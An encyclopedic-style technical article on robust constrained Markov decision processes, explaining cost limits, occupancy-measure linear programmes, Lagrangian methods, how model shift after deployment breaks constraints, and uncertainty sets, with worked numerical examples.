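# Robust constrained Markov decision processes and constraint satisfaction under model shift

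## Constrained decision problems and the models they are solved in

A robust constrained Markov decision process models repeated decisions in which an expected cost must stay within a limit even though nobody knows exactly how the system will respond to each decision. It combines two older lines of work in operations research and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error). Researchers studying constrained problems usually assume they know how the system behaves and study how much reward is possible within a cost limit. Those studying robust problems look for decisions that work well across a set of possible systems, usually with no cost limit. Both approaches are needed because a controller can stay within its limit in the simulator where it was trained and then exceed it on the real machine.

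### States, actions, costs and the limit

At each step of a Markov decision process (MDP), a system is in some state s, a decision-maker picks an action a, and the system moves at random to a next state s'. The transition model P gives the probability P(s' | s, a) of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for picking actions. A policy is stationary if its action probabilities π(a | s) depend only on the current state.

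*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network controller that maximises the bitrate delivered to users while keeping total energy use within a budget. The state might be the amount of data waiting and the signal quality, and the action might be the transmission power. The reward r(s, a) is then the number of bits delivered in a step, the cost c(s, a) is the energy used in that step, and the limit b is the energy budget.

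A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, mentions an older reading in which 1 − γ is the probability that the process ends at each step. On that reading a run lasts two steps on average when γ = 0.5, and a hundred when γ = 0.99. The expected discounted reward and cost of a policy are

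J_r(π, P) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] and J_c(π, P) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ].

Both depend on the transition model as well as on the policy. A constrained MDP (CMDP) is the problem

maximise J_r(π, P) over policies π, subject to J_c(π, P) ≤ b,

with one such inequality for each cost if there are several. The limit applies to an average over runs. A policy can meet it and still exceed b in many individual runs, so long as the others fall far enough below.

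Many papers, including that of Lu and colleagues, instead write the constraint as a floor θ on a second reward u. This is equivalent to a ceiling b on the cost c, with c = −u and b = −θ.

### A machine that has to stop for inspection

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, analyse a two-state process small enough to solve by hand. It can represent a machine that needs occasional inspection. In its working state s0, the machine earns 1 per step. Action a0 keeps it there, and action a1 tries to move it to the inspection state s1, where it earns nothing. The attempt fails with probability p, leaving the machine in s0. From s1 it always returns to s0. The machine starts in s0 and the discount factor is 0.5. Here, the expected discounted number of inspection visits must be at least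 0.1. (As a cost, each visit counts −1 and the limit is b = −0.1.) Ma and colleagues set the minimum at 1, which is impossible to meet at this discount factor because even a machine that attempts an inspection at every opportunity and never fails reaches only 2/3.

A stationary policy here is a single number, the probability x of choosing a1 in s0. At each step in s0 the machine moves to s1 with probability q = x(1 − p). Let V be the expected discounted reward from s0. The machine earns 1 at once. With probability 1 − q it is in s0 again one step later, and with probability q it passes through s1, earns nothing there and is back after two steps. So

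V = 1 + 0.5(1 − q)V + 0.25qV, which gives J_r = 1/(0.5 + 0.25q).

The same bookkeeping for the discounted visits W gives

W = 0.5(1 − q)W + 0.5q(1 + 0.5W), and so W = 0.5q/(0.5 + 0.25q).

The two quantities add up to 2 for every q, because the machine is always in one state or the other and the discounted steps total 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Each unit of inspection therefore reduces the reward by one unit, so the best policy inspects only as much as the constraint requires. Setting W = 0.1 gives q = 2/19, about 0.1053. If p = 0.5, then x = 0.2105 and the reward is 1.9.

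| Policy at p = 0.5 | x | Discounted reward | Discounted visits | Floor of 0.1 met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attempt an inspection | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | No |
| Constrained optimum | 0.2105 | 1.9 | 0.1 | Yes, exactly |
| Attempt at every step in s0 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Yes |

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

Larger problems need a general method, and the obvious one, optimising directly over action probabilities, runs into trouble. The return contains products of the probabilities chosen at successive steps, and as Grand-Clément shows with a five-state example, it need not be a concave function of the policy. A change of variable removes the difficulty. The discounted occupancy measure of a policy is

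μ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the discounted time that the system spends in state s taking action a. Reward and cost are then plain weighted sums, J_r = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) and J_c = Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a), and both are linear in μ.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The time spent in a state has to match the flow into it. If ρ is the distribution of the starting state, then for every state s'

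Σ_a μ(s', a) = ρ(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s' | s, a) μ(s, a).

These equations, together with μ ≥ 0, are also sufficient. Any μ that satisfies them gives a stationary policy π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b), with arbitrary choices in states that the system never visits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains that every policy, even one that uses past history, therefore has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure and hence the same reward and costs. In a CMDP with a known transition model, policies that use memory therefore cannot outperform the best stationary policy.

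The CMDP is now a linear programme that standard solvers can handle. It maximises a linear function of μ subject to the flow equations and the linear inequality Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b. For the inspection machine at p = 0.5, the solution puts 1.5 on (s0, a0), 0.4 on (s0, a1) and 0.1 on s1. Dividing 0.4 by the s0 total of 1.9 gives x = 0.2105.

The linear programme also explains why the best policy may have to randomise, which an ordinary MDP never requires. The flow equations define a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A linear objective always has an optimum at some corner, so without a cost limit some deterministic policy is optimal. A cost limit cuts the polytope and creates new corners on the cut, between old ones. With |S| states and one limit, a corner solution has at most |S| + 1 non-zero entries, and every state that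 the system visits accounts for at least one of them. The policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions. In the inspection example that state is s0.

Forbidding randomisation can substantially reduce the reward. The machine's best deterministic stationary policy earns 1.6 instead of 1.9, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and worst policies. The post also proves that checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. People may still want deterministic policies, for example in medical treatment, where Grand-Clément notes that a random choice between options is hard to explain to practitioners.

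A cost limit also makes the optimal policy depend on where the system starts, which it does not in an ordinary MDP. In the blog post's two-state example, a process that starts in the left-hand state with probability 2/3 should stay there half the time, but one that always starts there should never leave.

### The limit as a price

The Lagrangian offers a second route, and most learning algorithms for CMDPs take it. It replaces the limit by a price λ ≥ 0 on cost:

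L(π, λ) = J_r(π, P) − λ(J_c(π, P) − b).

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, since the term λb does not depend on the policy. The dual problem minimises this maximum over λ. In a CMDP with one known transition model, and under mild regularity conditions, the dual and the constrained problem have the same value. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason, which is that reward and cost are linear in the same occupancy measure. They therefore merge into a single return, and a classical minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. This argument requires reward and cost to share one transition model P, so it fails when they can each have a different worst-case model.

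The inspection machine shows that the optimal Lagrange multiplier does not always identify which policy to use. Since J_r = 2 − W, the Lagrangian is 2 − W + λ(W − 0.1). When λ is below 1, the best policy never inspects. When λ is above 1, the best policy attempts an inspection at every step in s0. When λ is exactly 1, every policy scores 1.9, the optimal value of the constrained problem, so the policy that never inspects scores as well as any other. More generally, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that whenever the constrained optimum has to randomise, infinitely many policies maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, and a given one of them is not guaranteed to respect the limit.

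Primal-dual algorithms have this problem. They alternate between improving the policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and adjusting the multiplier according to how far the policy is from the limit. On the inspection machine, such a method can swing between never inspecting and always trying to, as the multiplier moves above and below 1. The average over iterations converges even when the individual policies do not, so the classical guarantees are for a mixed policy, which draws one of the stored policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. Here a mixed policy could use x = 0 with probability 3/4 and x = 1 with probability 1/4. Its expected reward is 1.9 and its expected visits are 0.1, the same as for the optimum, but three machines in four would never go in for inspection. Lu and colleagues warn against mixed policies in safety-critical settings for this reason, and because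 they require storing every policy along the way.

Their own remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty on violations. For the inspection machine at λ = 1, the penalty breaks the tie and makes x = 0.2105 the only maximiser. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead makes the current multiplier part of the state, so that the action can change with it.

### The model in training and the model in use

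Every calculation so far took P as given. In practice, designers compute a policy in a nominal model P0, which is a simulator or an estimate from data, and run it in a system whose true transition model, the deployment model P*, they do not know. They need J_c(π, P*) ≤ b but can check only that J_c(π, P0) ≤ b.

The most studied source of mismatch is estimation error. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, described the usual practice of the time as estimating the transition probabilities from historical data and then computing the optimal policy as if the estimates were exact. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, wrote that estimation errors limit the application of MDPs to real problems because optimal solutions may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. To see how large these errors can be,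 suppose the inspection machine's engineers watched 20 attempts and saw 10 fail. Their estimate is p = 0.5, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.72.

More observations of the real system would narrow that interval, but more simulated data would not help with simulator error, where the simulator has the dynamics wrong. Ma and colleagues imitate this error in one experiment on a small grid. During training, every move goes where the agent intends, but in the test environment the floor is slippery.

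Physical systems also change after data collection ends. Ma and colleagues mention ageing equipment and mechanical failure in robots, and for self-driving cars Kitamura and colleagues list road conditions, weather and the state of the vehicle's components. The formalism assumes one fixed P*, so it fits slow drift of this kind poorly. It also fits poorly when other agents are involved. The transition model of a car on a road includes the reactions of other drivers, who may respond to an automated car differently from how they responded to the human drivers in the data. In that case, deploying the policy moves P* away from P0.

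### Optimising against the worst model in a set

The robust MDP is the standard response when only the reward is at stake. It replaces P0 by an uncertainty set U of transition models and solves

maximise over π the minimum over P in U of J_r(π, P).

Researchers had studied sets of transition matrices since at least 1973, but the modern theory dates from two 2005 papers, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and the other Iyengar (2005), the journal version of Iyengar's report. Iyengar attached a set of possible next-state distributions to each state and action, and imagined an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst distributions. If the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for the others, a condition called rectangularity, the step-by-step recursion that solves ordinary MDPs still works, except that each step now includes a minimisation over the set.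 Nilim and El Ghaoui derived a matching recursion by treating the problem as a game between the controller and nature. In the conference version of their work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, they built the sets from statistical confidence regions and found that robustness adds only a logarithmic factor to the computing time.

Neither paper sets a limit on a second cost. The linear programme that handles such limits does not work for robust MDPs because, as Grand-Clément points out, the flow equations contain P, so the set of attainable occupancy measures changes with each model in U. A robust MDP on its own also protects only the reward. For the inspection machine, its solution is never to inspect, which earns 2 whatever the value of p.

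## Why a limit met in training is broken after deployment

The constrained optimum for the inspection machine meets the floor of 0.1 exactly, but only if half of attempted inspections fail. Suppose the engineers compute x = 0.2105 for p = 0.5, but attempts on the real machine fail with probability 0.75. The chance of moving to inspection at each working step then falls from 0.1053 to 0.0526, and discounted visits fall from 0.1 to 0.051, about half of what the constraint requires. The reward rises from 1.9 to 1.949 because the machine spends more time working, so an operator who watched only the reward would see an improvement and miss the violation.

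### No slack at the limit

The policy failed because its cost in training was already at the limit b, which is the normal result of maximising reward under a limit. Suppose every policy that is optimal without the limit has a cost above b, and consider a policy π with a cost strictly below b. Mixing a small enough share of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy measure into π's raises the reward while keeping the cost below b, so π is not optimal under the limit. The constrained optimum therefore has a cost of exactly b whenever the limit makes a difference, and any change in the transition model that raises this cost causes a violation.

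Better estimates make these violations smaller but not rarer. If the true p is 0.5 and the engineers estimate it from 20 attempts, they set x too low whenever they see fewer than 10 failures, which happens 41 per cent of the time. With 2,000 attempts, they set x too low 49 per cent of the time, because the estimate is less likely to be exactly right, but the typical shortfall is far smaller.

Learning algorithms rarely reach the exact optimum, so a trained policy may fall slightly below the limit by chance, or may already exceed it. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) ran a standard algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), directly in the deployment environment, without a simulator. CPO still frequently deployed policies that exceeded the limit. They attribute this to CPO's guarantee, which bounds the size of the violation at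 each update but does not rule violations out.

### How small errors add up

A bound on the damage needs a measure of how far apart two models are. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is ½ Σ |p − q|, the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Let ε₀ be this distance between the starting-state distributions in training and deployment. For the transitions, take the distance between the next-state distributions of P0 and P* for each state and action. Let ε_T(π) be the average of these distances, weighted by the discounted time that π spends in each state and action under P0. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and c_max, then

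|J_c(π, P*) − J_c(π, P0)| ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) · [ ε₀ + γ ε_T(π)/(1 − γ) ].

Tangri and Calliess use this form of the bound, which is a version of the simulation lemma, introduced by Kearns and Singh in 2002. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) proves a closely related result for costs, using a telescoping argument that also works here.

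The total discounted cost from any state lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), so moving a share ε₀ of the starting probability can change the expected cost by at most ε₀ c_max/(1 − γ), which is the first term. The second term comes from comparing runs that follow P0 for their first t transitions and P* from then on. With t = 0, a run follows the deployment model throughout, and as t grows it approaches the nominal model. Runs that switch after t and t + 1 transitions differ in a single transition, which affects only the costs from step t + 1 onwards. Their expected costs therefore differ by at most γ^(t+1) c_max/(1 − γ) times the expected gap at step t. The second term is the sum of these bounds over t.

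The factor 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, appears twice because an error can occur at any step and affect every later cost. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the error as growing with the square of the effective horizon.

The bound is informative for the inspection machine. The two models differ only in what happens after an attempt, by 0.25, and attempts take up 0.4 of the 2 discounted steps, so the average transition gap ε_T is 0.05. The bound on the change in visits is 0.1, and the actual change is 0.049. The bound quickly becomes useless over longer horizons. With γ = 0.99, costs of up to 1 per step, the same starting states and an ε_T of 0.01, it is 99, while the total cost cannot exceed 100.

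Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why it can be so loose. The usual proof misplaces a further 0.01 of the probability at every step. After 100 steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it keeps adding. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two models instead. If the gap is at most δ in every state, the two state distributions still overlap by at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps, and the largest possible difference in cost, for c_max = 1, is

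1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 49.75, about half the earlier one. A two-state system reaches it. In the nominal model, the system always stays in a state with zero cost, while in deployment it has a 0.01 chance at each step of moving to a state that has a cost of 1 per step and no exit. When δ is much smaller than 1 − γ, the two bounds nearly agree. At δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.98 and the earlier one is 0.99.

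The original bound can also be exact, because ε_T is an average and the error may be concentrated in one place. Suppose that under the nominal model the first action leads to a permanent cost-free state, but in reality it leads to a permanent state that costs 1 per step. The first step accounts for only 0.01 of the discounted time, so ε_T is 0.01, but the actual cost is 99 higher than predicted.

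In most systems, model errors have a smaller effect. Many systems recover from a bad transition, as the inspection machine does when it returns to work, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Total variation also exaggerates some differences. If two deterministic simulators place a robot's foot a millimetre apart, the total variation distance between their predictions is 1, the maximum. Ma, Bastani and colleagues allow other distances, which compare the models only on functions that could represent future cost. If cost varies smoothly with position, a millimetre's difference then produces only a small distance.

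### Selecting for optimistic errors

Those bounds apply to one policy at a time. An optimiser searches a huge number of policies for one with a high reward and a predicted cost no greater than b, and this search can favour policies whose costs the model underestimates, even if the model is unbiased across all policies. Suppose that 20 policies each have a true cost 10 per cent above the limit and a higher reward than any policy that meets it. Suppose also that the model's errors about their costs are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the limit. Each policy then has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to meet the limit. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them will appear to do so, in which case the optimiser will choose a policy that breaks the limit.

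The argument requires the errors to differ between policies. For the inspection machine, they all come from the estimate of a single number, p. If that estimate is too low, the model overstates the visits of every policy that attempts any. Selection has no effect in that case, or on a policy that someone fixed before fitting the model, and it has little effect if the model reliably overstates costs.

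Model error matters most when the optimiser can move far from the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, which splits the error into the model's average error on the data and the divergence between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data. A model can therefore be accurate on its data but badly wrong about a new policy. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes an extreme case in learning from demonstrations, where the states met in deployment never occur in training and even unlimited training data does not help.

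Researchers call the general problem model exploitation. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that it can produce policies that perform substantially worse in reality than the model predicted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that any two models are exploitable on the set of all stationary policies, unless they agree on every ranking or one of them gives all policies the same return. The result still holds if only near-optimal policies are considered. It is stated for rewards, but it also applies to expected discounted costs because they have the same mathematical form.

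A reversed ranking does not necessarily violate the constraint, since both policies may have costs below b. The reversal may also be tiny, and the paper shows when large ones are impossible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of at most 0.01 everywhere, two models cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than 1 unit of return each, as long as the effective horizon is at most 11 steps. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, so this result does not apply.

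The experiments of Ma, Bastani and colleagues are consistent with selection. They generated 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds and trained for 30 rounds in each. In every round they solved the CMDP's linear programme in the current learned model, ran the resulting policy to collect 500 samples, and refitted the model. With no allowance for model error, this method broke the limit more often than any other variant they tried, although it approached the true optimum as data accumulated. When they added a penalty to the cost of rarely sampled actions and adjusted the penalty's size using the costs they observed, they saw no violations in any gridworld.

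This does not isolate the effect of selection, because an exact solution of the linear programme also has no slack and would often break the limit even if its errors were unbiased. Comparing predicted with actual costs for the chosen policies would distinguish the two, since selection would make actual costs higher than predicted on average, while unbiased errors would average out.

### A different starting state

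A policy can also break its limit when the dynamics are exactly as modelled but the distribution of starting states differs from the one used in training. The ε₀ term in the bound accounts for this shift, which is easier to check than a shift in the transitions. For a fixed policy, J_c is the average of the expected costs from each starting state, weighted by the probability of starting there. Engineers who trust their transition model can therefore compute those costs once and see which starting distributions keep J_c within b.

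Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a simulated pendulum whose pivot is at the surface of a body of water. The controller must balance the pendulum upright while keeping within limits on time under water and energy (measured by squared torque). They computed the best policy for starts near the top, for starts near the bottom and for uniformly random starts. They then drew 100 random starting distributions and counted how often each policy kept both limits and came within 0.01 of the best achievable reward. The policy for uniformly random starts did so in 51 per cent of cases, the one for starts near the top in 33 per cent and the one for starts near the bottom in 1 per cent.

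The upright-start policy broke the torque limit under most other starting distributions. Balancing from the top takes very little torque, so the policy could use large torques in positions it rarely reached and still keep the average within the limit. Those positions became common when the start changed. The other two policies used torque more cautiously and stayed within the limits under more distributions, but earned less reward.

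Checking the reward is harder, because the best achievable reward depends on the starting distribution and finding it normally means solving the CMDP again. Tercan and Ozay avoid solving it again by using the dual of the linear programme. The starting distribution appears only in the dual's objective, so a dual solution for one starting distribution stays feasible for all others and gives an upper bound on their best achievable reward. On 100 random CMDPs with 100 states each, the median bound was within 0.3 per cent of the true optimum even for the most distant starting distributions. Two alternative bounds were off by up to 9 and 61 per cent. For the pendulum, the dual bound cut the computation time from about 16 minutes to 0.03 seconds.

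Altman and Shwartz examined the continuity and stability of CMDPs in *Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1991), but Tercan and Ozay note a lack of numerical methods for measuring the effect on performance. Continuity of the optimum also does little to help once a policy is deployed. If p rises to 0.75 on the inspection machine, the engineers can recompute x as 0.421 and keep the optimal value at exactly 1.9, but the old policy makes only half the required visits.

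### Violations in perturbed tests

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which policies were trained to meet cost limits on ten simulated control tasks, then tested with changed physical properties, such as the length of a pole or of a walking robot's thigh. As the changes grew, rewards fell and costs rose further above the limits. In a larger comparison on six tasks, with limits of around 0.1, agents trained without robustness exceeded the limit by an average of 0.18 to 0.19 under perturbations not seen in training. Agents trained for robust reward alone did little better, at 0.17 to 0.19. Making the cost constraint robust reduced the excess to between 0.10 and 0.12, so total costs were still about double the limit.

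The problem also occurs outside robotics. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes care. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient and tested it on nine others whose bodies responded differently to insulin. The targets were a clinical risk index below 5 and blood glucose within the healthy range more than 80 per cent of the time. Seven of the algorithms met both targets on the training patient but missed both on average for the new patients, while the eighth failed in training as well. For the other seven, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74 and 78 per cent.

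Training on one patient is a severe test, and the test episodes ran for seven simulated days instead of one, which may explain part of the drop. The targets were also clinical measures, not the cost signal the algorithms had trained on. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on a simulated running robot, and all of them met their limits during training. When the dynamics changed, the policy trained on perturbed dynamics stayed within its limit and earned the most reward, although it had earned less than the others in training.

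### Tightening the limit in training

An obvious remedy is to train with a stricter limit, b − m, and keep the margin m as slack for deployment. If ε(π) is the right-hand side of the model-error bound, a policy that meets the stricter limit in training satisfies

J_c(π, P*) ≤ b − m + ε(π).

Tangri and Calliess prove the corresponding result for their setting. The guaranteed slack is the margin minus the policy's model error, apart from a small correction for cutting runs short. The margin therefore has to cover the final policy's model error, but nobody knows that error when choosing the margin, and changing the margin changes the policy.

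This goes wrong with the inspection machine. Suppose the engineers learn that p might be 0.75, which would leave their policy 0.049 short of the floor. They add exactly 0.049 to the floor and retrain at p = 0.5.

| Floor used in training | x | Visits at p = 0.5 | Visits at p = 0.75 | Reward at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 1.900 |
| 0.149 | 0.321 | 0.149 | 0.077 | 1.851 |
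| 0.190 | 0.421 | 0.190 | 0.100 | 1.810 |

The new policy still misses the real floor of 0.1. It relies on more attempts, so the error in p affects it more. When p rises to 0.75, its visits drop by about 0.07, compared with 0.049 for the original policy, and the added margin is too small to offset this drop. The engineers have to train with nearly double the original floor before the policy meets the real floor at p = 0.75.

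Here the right margin follows from the worst value of p, which is known. If it were unknown, the margin could be set from the model-error bound, but in the earlier example with γ = 0.99 that would require a margin of 99 out of a possible 100. Selecting among many policies makes a fixed margin even less reliable. With a margin of one standard deviation, the chance that at least one of the 20 over-limit policies appears to meet the limit falls from 97 to 37 per cent, but it rises to 99 per cent if the optimiser has 200 such policies to choose from.

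Tangri and Calliess point out that domain randomisation, which trains on many simulated models and optimises the average across them, also offers no safety guarantee at deployment. Ma, Bastani and colleagues use a penalty that suits the problem better, because it requires a larger margin for policies that rely on poorly sampled actions. But they found that the penalty their theory requires can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint.

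## Uncertainty sets and the worst-case cost limit

Instead of relying on a fixed safety margin, the robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) works out the worst possible error for each policy separately. It takes an uncertainty set U of transition models and solves

maximise over π the minimum over P in U of J_r(π, P),
subject to the maximum over P in U of J_c(π, P) ≤ b.

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, proposed this combination so that a policy trained in a simulator could keep its safety guarantee in the real world. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that crashes because its battery runs out sooner than the training model predicted.

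The proof of the guarantee takes one line. If P* lies in U and π satisfies the robust constraint, then

J_c(π, P*) ≤ max over P in U of J_c(π, P) ≤ b.

Likewise, the deployed policy earns at least its worst-case reward. The cost guarantee holds even if the policy is not optimal or the training algorithm has not converged, provided the worst-case cost is computed correctly. It also holds when the policy is chosen from many candidates, because the inequality applies to every policy that satisfies the robust constraint.

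The constraint is guaranteed to hold only if P* lies in U. Suppose the inspection machine's engineers know only that the failure probability p is between 0.25 and 0.75. Visits are fewest at p = 0.75, so the engineers set x = 0.421 to give exactly 0.1 visits there. If p is 0.8, just outside the interval, visits fall to 0.081, about a fifth below the floor. The robust optimum has no slack in its worst model, just as the ordinary optimum has none in the nominal model, so a model just outside U can violate the constraint.

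The limit may also hold when P* lies outside U. For example, at p = 0.1 fewer attempts fail, so the machine makes more visits than it needs. But enlarging U for safety can leave the problem with no solution. If the interval for p extends beyond 0.895, even an attempt at every step gives too few visits in the worst case.

### Lists of models and parameter intervals

The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of models, such as a simulator with normal settings and the same simulator with each of several faults. Checking a policy then takes one ordinary cost calculation per model. Finding a good policy can be much harder. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding even a near-optimal policy for a finite list can be NP-hard. A finite list also limits the worst case to the listed models, and the real system may lie somewhere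 between them.

An example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much this can matter. A device has two modes, A and B, and each change of mode costs 1. At every step, the next mode is A with probability θ, regardless of the current mode. The device starts in A, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. If θ = 1, the device never changes mode and the cost is 0. If θ = 0, it moves to B at the first step and stays there, at a cost of 1. Both models therefore satisfy a cost limit of 1. But if θ = 0.5, the device changes mode with probability 0.5 at every step, and the expected discounted cost is 5.

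An interval for the unknown parameter covers the cases in between. The worst value may lie inside the interval, so testing only the end points is not enough. The device's cost, (1 − θ)(1 + 18θ), peaks at 5.01 when θ is about 0.47. With one or two unknown parameters, engineers can evaluate the cost on a fine grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. An interval also covers only errors in the parameters that someone thought to include, so if a simulator leaves out wind, no range of friction values will correct it.

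### Balls around the nominal model

When designers don't know which parameter is wrong, they usually choose as the uncertainty set a ball containing every model within some radius ρ of P0. They normally apply the radius to each state and action separately. Let p0 be the nominal distribution of the next state after some action, and let p be another candidate distribution.

Suppose an action can lead to three states, with expected future costs of 0, 5 and 10 and nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal mean is 2. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows up to 0.1 of the probability to move between states. The worst case moves 0.1 from the state with cost 0 to the state with cost 10, which changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and raises the mean to 3.

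The table compares five common sets at ρ = 0.1. Its last column adds a fourth state that has a future cost of 100 and zero probability of coming next under the nominal model. The Wasserstein distance requires distances between states, so the example places them on a line in order of cost, one unit apart.

| Set | Which p it contains | Worst mean | Worst mean with the fourth state |
|---|---|---|---|
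| Total variation | Those that move at most ρ of the probability | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| Contamination | p = (1 − ρ)p0 + ρq, for any distribution q | 2.80 | 11.80 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ p log(p/p0) ≤ ρ | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (p − p0)²/p0 ≤ ρ | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Wasserstein | Those with probability moved times distance moved at most ρ in total | 2.50 | 11.00 |

The same radius allows different amounts of model shift in different rows. A KL radius of 0.1 allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.22, so the third column does not show that KL sets are harsher in general.

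The more basic difference, shown in the last column, is that KL and chi-squared sets let nature change the probabilities of outcomes that are possible under the nominal model, but never add new outcomes, because any probability placed where p0 is zero makes the distance infinite. If the simulator is deterministic, a KL or chi-squared ball of any radius contains only the simulator itself, and the robust problem is the same as the ordinary one. Ma and colleagues used a deterministic training environment in their slippery-floor experiment, so these balls would have added no robustness. They used a ball in Euclidean distance instead, which allows new outcomes.

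Total variation and contamination sets have the opposite fault, because they allow impossible transitions. Under contamination, the system follows the nominal model with probability 1 − ρ and can otherwise move to any state. For a robot crossing a room, that includes jumping to the top of the stairs from anywhere in the building. A Wasserstein set restricts long jumps by weighting the probability moved by the distance it moves. If the fourth state were 18 units beyond the third instead of one, the worst-case mean would stay at 2.5. Designers can also rule out impossible jumps by listing the states that can follow each action and allowing only those.

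Finding the worst p looks like a search over as many numbers as there are states, but for these sets it is usually much easier. For total variation, a program sorts the next states by cost and moves probability from the cheapest to the most expensive until it has used up the radius. For KL sets, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a dual form that replaces the search with one over a single number. In terms of costs it is

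max over p of E_p[V] = min over η > 0 of { η log E_p0[exp(V/η)] + ηρ },

where V is the future cost of the next state. In the three-state example the best η is about 8.6, which gives the 3.61 in the table. They also show what happens when the radius is very large. Once ρ reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model, nature can make any possible next state certain. The problem then becomes one of avoiding the worst path that could conceivably occur, however unlikely it is. In the example this happens at a radius of about 2.3.

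Researchers often call problems with such balls distributionally robust because p is a distribution over next states. The term also covers formulations with an ambiguity set, whose members are distributions over whole transition models.

### Rectangular sets

Over a whole run, nature must choose a next-state distribution for every state and action. If its choice in one state restricts its choices in others, even checking a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors.

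In one example, a traveller moves at random along one-way roads between n towns. There is only one action, so the policy plays no part. The traveller starts in a home town, and every step spent anywhere else costs 1. In each model in U, the probabilities of leaving a town add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of entering it from all the towns. The second condition means that the probabilities for different towns can't be chosen independently, and it limits the average time between visits home to at most n steps. With discounting, the cost is highest if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if some route visits every town once and then returns home. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so deciding whether the worst-case cost reaches a given level is NP-hard too. Kitamura and colleagues note that without further structure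 it is NP-hard even to approximate the worst case.

Rectangular sets avoid this difficulty by making nature's choices independent. There are three common kinds:

- In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature chooses the next-state distribution separately for each state and action. Formally, U is the product of sets U(s, a), one for each pair.
- In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. If one patch of floor is slippery, for example, a robot may slip there whichever way it tries to move.
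- In an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a blend of r underlying distributions, P(s' | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) w_i(s'). The weights φ_i are known, and nature chooses each w_i separately from its own set. In a medical model, the w_i might describe a few underlying courses of a disease, which each treatment combines in known proportions.

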